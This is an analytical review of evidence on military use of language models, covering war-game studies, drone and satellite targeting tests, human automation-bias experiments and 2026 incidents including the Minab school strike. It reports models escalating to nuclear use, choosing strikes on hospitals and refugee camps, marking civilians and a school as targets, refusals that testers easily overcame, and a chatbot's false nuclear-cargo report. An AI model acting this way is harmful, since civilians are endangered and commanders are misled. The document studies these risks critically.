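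Nuclear use occurred in under 2 per cent of answers in one experiment, while Payne's figure was 95 per cent of games, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both. The figures differ partly because one counts answers and the other counts games. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one use (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). The rest of the difference probably comes from counting threats, from each move provoking the next, and from rules that reward force. For a headquarters that consults an LLM throughout a crisis, the risk over the whole crisis matters more than the risk per answer.

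### Counting strikes on civilians

Escalation scores don't show whom a model would attack, so *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the Rivera game to test this. In each game, six unnamed countries fought a 14-turn air war in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and Llama-3.1 each played 30 games. Each turn, a country could take three actions from a list of 30. Half of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

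The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per game:

civilian target rate = (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ᵣ) ÷ *R*

Here *C*₁ is the number of strikes on civilian targets in the first game, *C*ᵣ the number in the last, and *R* the number of games. Gemini-2.5 made 27 such strikes in 30 games, so its rate is 27 ÷ 30 = 0.90. The dual-use target rate is calculated the same way, using strikes on dual-use targets. Under IHL, an attack on a civilian hospital breaches the duty of distinction, while an attack on a bridge may be lawful if the military gain justifies the expected harm.

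| Model | Civilian target rate (95% interval) | Games with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 20 of 30 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | about a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 5 of 30 | 14.77 |

The strikes were spread unevenly across games, which the averages don't show. All 27 of Gemini-2.5's strikes came from five games, and it hit no civilian target in the other 25. Someone who tried the model a few times could easily have concluded that it never attacks civilians. This unevenness also makes the intervals wide, and only the difference between Llama-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically reliable.

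Six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices, and a player picking at random would hit civilian targets about 42 times. By that measure, even Llama-3.1 mostly avoided them. But doing better than chance is a low standard for an armed force, since the law does not allow any deliberate attack on civilians. Mistaken identity cannot explain the attacks either, because the list of actions plainly identified the target as a hospital or a refugee camp.

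Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected death toll, averaged from three past attacks of the same kind, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall calls the tolls rough, but the rise appeared in all three models, which suggests that a short test may miss the worst behaviour.

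### Drone scenes and a school

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published in November 2026, reports tests of whether models can recognise civilians in pictures, which is a different task from choosing targets off a list. Vals AI is a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, and its customers include parts of the US government, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. It tested 14 current models from eight developers. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon among them.

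For the first test, the researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances, and took pictures from almost 200 drone viewpoints. They asked the models to mark targets in the pictures. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. IHL generally protects all of these.

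The models differed widely in how often they marked any target. Under ordinary instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79 per cent of trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 per cent, according to Albeu. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* gives 36 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These figures include legitimate targets, so they aren't error rates. NDTV reports that OpenAI's models were among the best and Anthropic's the worst, but a model that marks a target in only 6 per cent of trials has few chances to mark a civilian, so a low rate of marking civilians doesn't show that it can tell them from soldiers.

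In the second test, models reported whether people were visible in drone pictures. Strikes followed the positive reports, and most models continued after receiving images of the results. Claude Opus 5.5 helped identify four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children before it declined to continue. It wrote that its answers seemed to serve as "the confirmation step before strikes on people". Vals AI did not ask any model to decide on a strike, which models typically refuse to do. But it found that refusals in these tests were uncommon and easy to overcome.

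The third test used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a primary school stands next to a military complex. An American strike hit the school in February 2026. A wall has separated the two sites for years, and one image, from 2024 or 2025, shows a playground with children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target more often than any other model, in 22 of 32 trials (69 per cent) under ordinary instructions.

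The 69 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 32 trials. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 51 to 82 per cent. Claude would therefore probably mark this school more than half the time, but we can't tell from these trials whether the true rate is closer to one in two or four in five. The interval applies only to this school, and running more trials on Minab wouldn't show how often Claude would mark a different one.

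Anthropic and OpenAI responded that their rules already forbid what Vals AI did. Anthropic's spokesperson told reporters that the company bans users who do such things and had been working on further safeguards before the report came out. The spokesperson also said that the tests measured Claude's image recognition, not its role in any real operation. OpenAI said that it detects misuse, suspends accounts and is developing more safeguards.

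These replies deal with misuse by members of the public, which was Vals AI's main worry. In September, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) had announced a new classifier, a program that screens requests, but Vals AI found that no classifier blocked any of its requests. The replies are less relevant to armed forces, because Anthropic cannot see military users' requests and so could not ban those users for breaking its rules. Anthropic's spokesperson also repeated that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a claim the Minab result supports fairly well.

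### What the tests leave out

All these experiments used models that anyone can buy or download. Armed forces may get different versions, such as Claude Gov, and connect them to their own data. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* notes that Vals AI did not test systems that companies might supply to the military. A military version could do better if its developers trained it on military imagery, or worse if they removed some of its refusals.

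The models also worked without trained staff, so the tests measure their advice before anyone has checked it. An analyst who knew Minab might have spotted the school at once, and a legal adviser would have removed the refugee camp from Drinkall's list. But a tired analyst might also have accepted the model's answer, and experiments on people are better evidence of which is more likely.

Classified data could also make a model's errors more or less likely. A recent intelligence report might identify a building as a school, while an old one might describe it as part of a base and make the model more confident in its mistake. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy or performance in real American military work, so its results can't be used to estimate how many strikes in a hundred would be wrong.

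The experiments also had no real stakes. Payne suggests that models may escalate because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. That may be right, but comparing models with human players wouldn't settle the question, because officers in a war game aren't afraid of dying either. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) instead compares the moves of eight models in a simulated crisis over Greenland with what governments did in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. Leaders in those disputes faced real consequences, though each dispute was different and none involved this scenario.

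A high escalation score can't show that a model is worse than the staff it would advise without a human comparison. Jensen and colleagues did not collect experts' answers to their scenarios, partly because experts disagree so much, and Drinkall and Payne had no human players. Some researchers don't aim to predict behaviour in a real war. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to test theories about how states interact, and does not claim that the models behave like real decision-makers.

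### Whether the prompts produce the results

A sceptic can say that these experiments mostly measure the researchers' own instructions. Payne's game is the clearest example. Its rules give territory to whichever side acts more forcefully, so a model that plays to win should escalate. One of the two leaders' profiles calls for high risk tolerance. In one scenario, the rising power's instructions include the words "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude repeated when it explained why it was pressing its advantage. Drinkall accepts that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged aggression. If 50 extra words can cut escalation by more than half, as Elbaum and Panter found, the original score is weak evidence about the model itself.

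The models' answers also depend on the options they are given. When Jensen and colleagues reran some escalation questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, the models chose it in 19 per cent of cases, usually to combine options or attach conditions. A staff officer who asked an open question might get that more careful kind of answer.

This objection rules out general claims such as "LLMs escalate" or "LLMs avoid nuclear war", because a researcher could design a game to support either one. But it doesn't make the models safe to rely on. Officers write prompts too, and in a crisis they would naturally include the details that changed the models' answers, such as deadlines and the name of their own country. In the nuclear benchmark, the average rate of nuclear choices was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of that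 gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, as Jensen and colleagues point out. The language of the request can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

Prompt wording cannot fully explain the models' answers. Jensen and colleagues gave each model the same words five times, changing only the order of the options, and got mixed answers to most escalation questions. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the nuclear rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not reliably raise it for the other five models.

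Elbaum and Panter draw the opposite conclusion from the same sensitivity to wording, arguing that armed forces can choose wording that makes a model less likely to escalate. This is a reasonable argument for preparation and easy to try, but the effect has been shown only on one small model in a game without an invasion. An LLM with standing instructions to de-escalate may also advise restraint when a threat would have stopped an attack, much as GPT-5.2's caution lost it every open-ended game against a rival model. A headquarters would have to decide which mistake it fears more, write the instructions accordingly, and make sure officers don't change them as a deadline approaches.

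## Experiments on people who use and check AI advice

Critics of military LLMs doubt that analysts will keep catching a model's mistakes, such as a school marked as a military target, before they cause harm. They worry mainly about firsthand exposure, meaning that soldiers, analysts and commanders use an LLM themselves, as opposed to being taught about it. They think such use builds trust faster than skill, so the people who are supposed to check the output check it less and less. Supporters of adoption reply that only direct use teaches people where a system fails. Jensen and Tadross, for instance, urged planners to start using LLMs now.

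Several experiments are relevant to these claims. Most of the participants were civilians or cadets. The advice usually came from a script rather than an LLM, which let the researchers decide when it would be wrong.

### Background in AI and willingness to follow it

The largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave its own judgment, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the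 advice was right.

They also scored each participant's background in AI. They measured knowledge with two quiz questions, familiarity by how much the person had heard or read about AI, and experience by the person's programming and use of applications they recognised as AI. The table shows how likely participants were to switch after AI advice.

| Measure of background | Lowest score | Peak, in between | Highest score |
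|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with some background in AI followed the AI more than people with none, and people with the most background followed it least. Both critics and supporters can therefore cite the result. But the initial increase, which helps the critics, was largest when background was measured by familiarity, which a person can get from the news without ever using a system. It was only five percentage points when background was measured by experience, which is closer to firsthand exposure.

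Half the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rose with their background in AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. This supports the view that people can learn when to follow AI advice. However, Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' background rather than assigning it, so they compared different people and did not track anyone's learning over time. They also ran the survey in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot.

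Being good at the task mattered about as much as knowing about AI. Participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after 18 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who identified none correctly.

### Cadets on the same task

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

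Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. The rounds include some in which the advice was right, so both percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice. The researchers estimate that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong advice (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians an 18.2 per cent chance (15.0 to 21.3). Their statistical model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

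This is encouraging for anyone who relies on officers to catch errors. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and West Point's teaching about AI explain the gap, though they say they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that many of the civilians were guessing or not trying, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The civilians got only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 per cent. The adjustment for practice scores reduces this problem, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability.

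Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the statistical model accounted for the other differences. The study therefore gives little reason to think that experience with AI was what protected the cadets.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Relying on testing is sensible, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong just as often as those "still in testing". Officers who trust a test report therefore depend on the honesty of whoever wrote it, which may be the supplier.

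### When nobody learns the right answer

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants were civilians, 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

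The robot's opinions were random. It introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs.

| | Undergraduates | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

People deferred to the machine even when it was not lifelike. A robot on a screen persuaded the undergraduates about as well as one standing in the room. In the online experiment, people still changed their answer 65 per cent of the time when a plain machine displayed its advice in a text box. Participants were somewhat more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which would offer civilians a little protection.

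Deferring to the robot was more reasonable than it looks, because participants were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers on average, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They wrongly assumed that the robot was capable, and they could not discover their mistake during the experiment because Holbrook and colleagues never told them which answers were right.

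The cadets could look at the wing again and see that the advice was wrong, but Holbrook's participants had nothing to check it against because the symbol had gone. The two experiments also counted somewhat different things, so the gap between 8 per cent and 58 per cent doesn't measure the effect of military training. In a headquarters, an analyst who opens the original drone footage is in a position like the cadets', while an analyst of any rank who sees only the LLM's summary of the footage is closer to the undergraduates.

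### Three months with an adviser

Those experiments lasted minutes, but in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in command-and-control exercises. The adviser was a talking robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Afterwards each cadet faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the civilians meant about 4 million deaths in total, while sacrificing all the soldiers meant about 6 million.

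The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half the cadets changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Of the 30, 16 ended with their original choice and 14 with a different one.

It is unsettling that future officers changed their minds so easily about whom to let die. But the robot had no more influence than the human adviser, so the result may reflect how people respond to advice in general more than how they respond to machines. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that answered three times without advice, and some people change their answers just because someone asks again. They didn't test cadets who had never worked with the adviser either, so we can't tell from this study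 whether three months of exposure made cadets easier to sway.

### Chatbots, reasoning and loss of skill

None of these participants could ask the adviser a question, so all the experiments above are open to a criticism made by Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton business school. He argues in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that showing people an "AI-generated answer" is a poor substitute for letting them decide when and how to consult a live assistant.

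Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a real chatbot in three experiments with 1,372 people. The participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. One group worked alone, while another could consult the chatbot as often as it liked (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). The second group did not know that the researchers had set the chatbot to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

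The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted the AI's wrong answers 80 per cent of the time, though other accounts give a somewhat lower figure. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using intuition or deliberate thought. The answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle can be checked in a few seconds with mental arithmetic, so people evidently don't always verify answers even when they easily can. However, the puzzles were unrelated to war, and wrong answers harmed nobody.

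Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* makes the critics' case, citing the Wharton study as evidence that LLMs can undermine human judgement. It says that people relied on the chatbot even when they knew it was wrong. This seems inconsistent with the study's design, since the participants did not know that the researchers had rigged the chatbot. Defense One also cites work at Princeton in which a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users made them more confident but no closer to the truth.

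But neither study measures skill loss. To do that, researchers would have to take the LLM away from people who had used it for months, then compare their unaided work with their earlier work and with that of similar people who had never used it. Shaw and Nave show a different problem, that people defer to the chatbot while they have it. A staff that defers too much can switch the software off for important decisions, but this won't help if they have lost the skill to make those decisions unaided.

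The worry about losing skill is still plausible. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write an Air Force Research Laboratory paper on how LLMs make people's thinking more alike, told Defense One that the models may discourage experienced analysts from using the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat settings said that, in the hurry to deploy the models, the Pentagon may not have set up any way to maintain users' skills. Unless someone records how well analysts work before they start using an LLM, any later decline will be hard to prove.

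In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Army research psychologist Michael Hay describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews had electronic checklists with automated cues and others had paper ones. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often, and they also talked less among themselves before acting. Headquarters staff rely on the same kind of conversation to catch errors. Hay also points out that an officer who is wrong after following his own judgement may look reckless, while one who is wrong after following the software can say he used the best tool available. The participants in these experiments had no careers at stake, so the results may understate deference to software in a real headquarters.

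### What officers say about trusting AI

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The armed forces will choose future generals and admirals from these experienced officers, most of whom were aged 36 to 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system used in a large war and rated how much they trusted the system in each. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the system's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians killed.

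On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 for systems that kept some human control and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.47 for those that killed between 1,000 and 2,000 civilians. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is.

The West Point cadets were wary too. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while comparable civilians clearly tended to agree. What soldiers tell researchers therefore gives little support to the idea that they naively believe in machines.

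But what people say about trust is a weak guide to what they do when they are tired and have many targets to review. Lushenko asked about hypothetical systems and did not observe anyone using one. Officers also prefer human control and trust a system more if a person is involved, but that extra trust is justified only if the person catches errors.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also ignore advice they should follow, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the analysed rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. On these figures, rejecting good advice was much more common than accepting bad advice. Whatever made the cadets less likely to accept bad advice did not make them noticeably less likely to reject good advice.

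The figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers say they looked at rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in four rounds out of nine, which would give about 524 easier rounds with any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis includes 516. If rounds with agreement were included, many of the "rejections" came from cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

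Aversion is not a safe option, because the software may be right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement. Similarly, an officer who has learned to ignore an LLM may bomb a school on the target list even after the LLM identifies it as a school.

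### What "a human in the loop" leaves open

Armed forces often answer worries about AI by saying that a human is in the loop, meaning that a person approves each decision. The simple arithmetic below, which uses only illustrative figures, shows why that isn't enough.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let 10 wrong targets through each day, while reviewers who catch 30 per cent let 35 through. In both cases a person has approved every target, so the headquarters can truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop.

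Reviewers also reject valid targets, and a commander will notice these rejections sooner than the errors that reviewers miss. The table adds an assumed rate of these rejections for three kinds of review.

| Type of review | Errors caught | Good targets rejected | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 865 | 10 |
| Hurried | 30% | 2% | 966 | 35 |
| Distrustful | 80% | 40% | 580 | 10 |

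The hurried review looks best to a commander who wants targets. It approves about 100 more targets than the careful one, and its 25 extra mistakes may not be discovered for weeks, if ever.

Reviewers' time is also limited. Twenty reviewers who work ten hours each, with no breaks, have 12 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. That might be enough to compare a proposal with two recent satellite images. It is probably not enough to find out who has used a building over the past year, the kind of check that would reveal a school next to a base. If the software proposes 3,000 targets and the staff stays the same size, each target gets 4 minutes. The former official who spoke to Defense One said that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces have worked through their prepared targets and commanders demand more.

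A second reviewer would help if the two worked independently. Two people who each catch 80 per cent of errors would together miss 2 of the 50 (50 × 0.2 × 0.2). But without more staff, each would have 6 minutes per target. And if both read the same LLM summary, they would tend to miss the same errors.

Better software may not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 2.5 per cent, but the reviewers relax and catch 30 per cent of errors instead of 80. About 17 or 18 wrong targets would then get through each day, compared with 10 before, and the error rate would have to fall to about 1.4 per cent to get back to 10. The drop from 80 to 30 per cent is invented, and with a smaller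 drop the new model might let fewer wrong targets through than the old one. A headquarters that measures only the software's accuracy therefore can't tell whether it is safer than before.

### Routine use or practice with known errors

What people learn from using an LLM depends on whether they find out when it is wrong, a distinction that critics and supporters both miss when they treat all exposure as the same. An Army recruiter whose chatbot suggests the wrong waiver will probably hear about it when the application comes back. An analyst who approves a wrong target may never find out, because nobody on the ground reports back and the next list has already arrived. Routine use can therefore teach people something about an LLM's mistakes in office work but very little about its mistakes in targeting. The critics' objection is strongest where the same person does both, since months of good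 results with reports and schedules may lead that person to trust the LLM's targeting advice without good reason.

In practice with known errors, an instructor puts wrong answers into an exercise, the trainee tries to find them, and the instructor then shows which ones the trainee missed. Airport security services do something similar when software adds pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards.

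The evidence indirectly favours this kind of exposure over routine use. Holbrook and colleagues show that people who get no feedback can defer even to random advice, though they had no comparison group that got feedback. In the aircraft task, people who had judged best during practice relied less on the AI, and the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that people stay more alert when they occasionally see a system fail. A direct test would assign some people to routine use and others to practice with errors, then compare them. Neither Horowitz and Kahn nor Kahn and colleagues did this.

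The popular remedy of making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's doesn't seem to be enough. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer first and still changed their minds most of the time.

Supporters of direct use are right that a lecture can't show an officer what a confident falsehood looks like in a report about his own sector. The evidence counts against giving officers the software and assuming they will become skilled through use. It does not favour keeping LLMs away from them until a war starts, because practice with known errors is itself firsthand exposure. The skill may also go out of date. An analyst who spent a year learning where Claude fails would have to start again when the Pentagon replaced it with another company's model.

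Hay argues that the Army can't assume civilian results will apply to soldiers who are exhausted and in danger, and wants it to run experiments at its combat training centres. A headquarters could also test its own reviewers by adding 50 known errors to its target reviews over ten days and removing, before any attack, those the reviewers missed. If they caught 15, the catch rate would be 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 19 to 44 per cent. That would be precise enough to rule out the 80 per cent its commander may have been counting on. The true rate could be even lower, because reviewers might try harder if they knew about the test, and planted errors might be easier to spot than real ones.

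## What has been observed in recent wars

American forces used LLMs on real intelligence during the 2026 war with Iran, but they have published almost nothing about how often the models were right. Officials have confirmed little except that AI helps them process data. Most of the details come from journalists' unnamed sources. Some widely repeated claims that an LLM helped with a strike are only inferences from the fact that a military system used in the strike contains one.

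### Marines in the Pacific

One of the first field trials took place while about 2,500 members of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit sailed the Pacific on three ships for much of 2024, training off South Korea, the Philippines, India and Indonesia. *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (O'Donnell, 2025) reported that Marines used generative AI to collect and interpret intelligence. The users sort foreign intelligence and warn their superiors of local threats, and they had never used generative AI for that work before, according to the extract on OODA Loop.

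Two officers described the tool to O'Donnell, so the trial almost certainly happened. But two users' impressions aren't enough to establish how accurate the tool was, and no one has published a count of its errors. The unit was also on exercise, when a wrong summary was unlikely to get anyone killed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that people who double-check an LLM's work are unlikely to catch every mistake, and a year later an analyst missed a serious one.

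### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, including details from its manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report, which circulated across the US military. Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's role and stopped the operation.

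CNN heard this from four unnamed people, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the underlying intelligence, responded to CNN. CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has disclosed what the chatbot mistook for nuclear components. We therefore can't tell whether a better model would have avoided the mistake.

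Even so, this is the clearest publicly known case of an LLM's error nearly causing a military action. It also shows a problem that experiments on automation bias mostly miss, because their participants usually know when advice comes from a machine. The commanders received a report formatted like any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Teaching commanders to question an LLM's answers won't help much if nobody tells them when an LLM wrote a report.

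Supporters of adoption can say that the staff caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, and critics can say that this was absurdly late. One incident can't show how often staff catch such errors, and journalists are more likely to hear about errors that someone caught than about errors nobody noticed. One of CNN's sources said that similar falsehoods had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community.

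### Claude and Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel launched their first strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon says American forces struck more than 2,000 targets within four days, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Business Standard. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Cooper of US Central Command credits AI with sifting data in seconds and says people keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

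Neither statement explains what the LLM did. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, an unnamed source who knows Claude's military capabilities says Claude mainly sifts and summarises intelligence reports and finds patterns, while people still run the targeting. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes a larger role, in which Claude ranks targets by strategic importance inside Maven and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

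| Claim about the Iran war | Who stands behind it | Is it about an LLM? |
|---|---|---|
| AI sifts data, and people decide what to attack | Admiral Cooper, on the record | Not specified |
| American forces struck more than 2,000 targets in four days | The Pentagon | No |
| The military processes about 1,000 potential targets a day | Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral | Not specified |
| Claude summarises intelligence reports | One unnamed source, quoted by CBS News | Yes |
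| Claude ranks targets and drafts legal justifications | Military Times, which names no source for it | Yes |
| Image recognition may help find missile launchers | Fabian Hoffmann, a missile expert outside government | No |

Both descriptions of Claude's work could be right, but the evidence for summarising is better, because it comes from someone who knows the system and Anthropic's terms allowed summarising. Ranking matters more to the debate, because a ranked list influences which buildings officers look at first and which they may never reach. If Claude did rank targets, the United States has already used an LLM for part of the work that many supporters of restraint want LLMs kept out of.

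Montgomery's often-quoted estimate may be too high, judging by the official numbers. He told CBS News that the military was striking most of the thousand potential targets it processed each day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If the four-day total was only slightly above 2,000, they hit about 330 a day over the next three days, or about a third of the thousand. The Pentagon's figures are minimums, and Montgomery may have had other days in mind. But he works at a think tank, and his figure is better read as an informed impression than as a measurement.

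### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that no American targeting error this century has killed more children. The article is the fullest account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry and relies on unnamed officials who took part in it.

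The death toll from the Minab strike is still uncertain. In March, the International Commission of Jurists (2026) put it at at least 175, while OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) cited a reported 168. In September, a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The last figure is probably the most reliable because the mission had months to investigate.

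The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land once inside the base. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the two sites by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website. At least one American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Seven years later, that database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

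Staff entered the site into Maven with this old label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare target lists in earlier wars, but Maven reduced much of that work to minutes before the attack on Iran. The White House wanted an overwhelming first blow, which left little time to finalise the targets. Hegseth had also dismantled most of the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine. The officials do not know whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

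According to the officials, some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says the function has already caught some.

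This suggests that on 28 February some staff were relying on a check that Maven did not perform, or did not perform well. In most experiments on overreliance, people accept a wrong answer from a machine, but at Minab these staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound. This mistake may be harder to prevent, because there is no answer on the screen for anyone to question.

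Former military officials, by contrast, told Semafor in March that humans were at fault for the strike because they had fed old data into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, told Military Times that the main problem was how close the school was to the base. In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. None of this contradicts the officials' account. People failed to update the database and approved the strike, but they may have checked less carefully because they trusted the software. A staff without Maven would also have received the old label, and nobody knows whether reviewers with more time would have noticed the playground.

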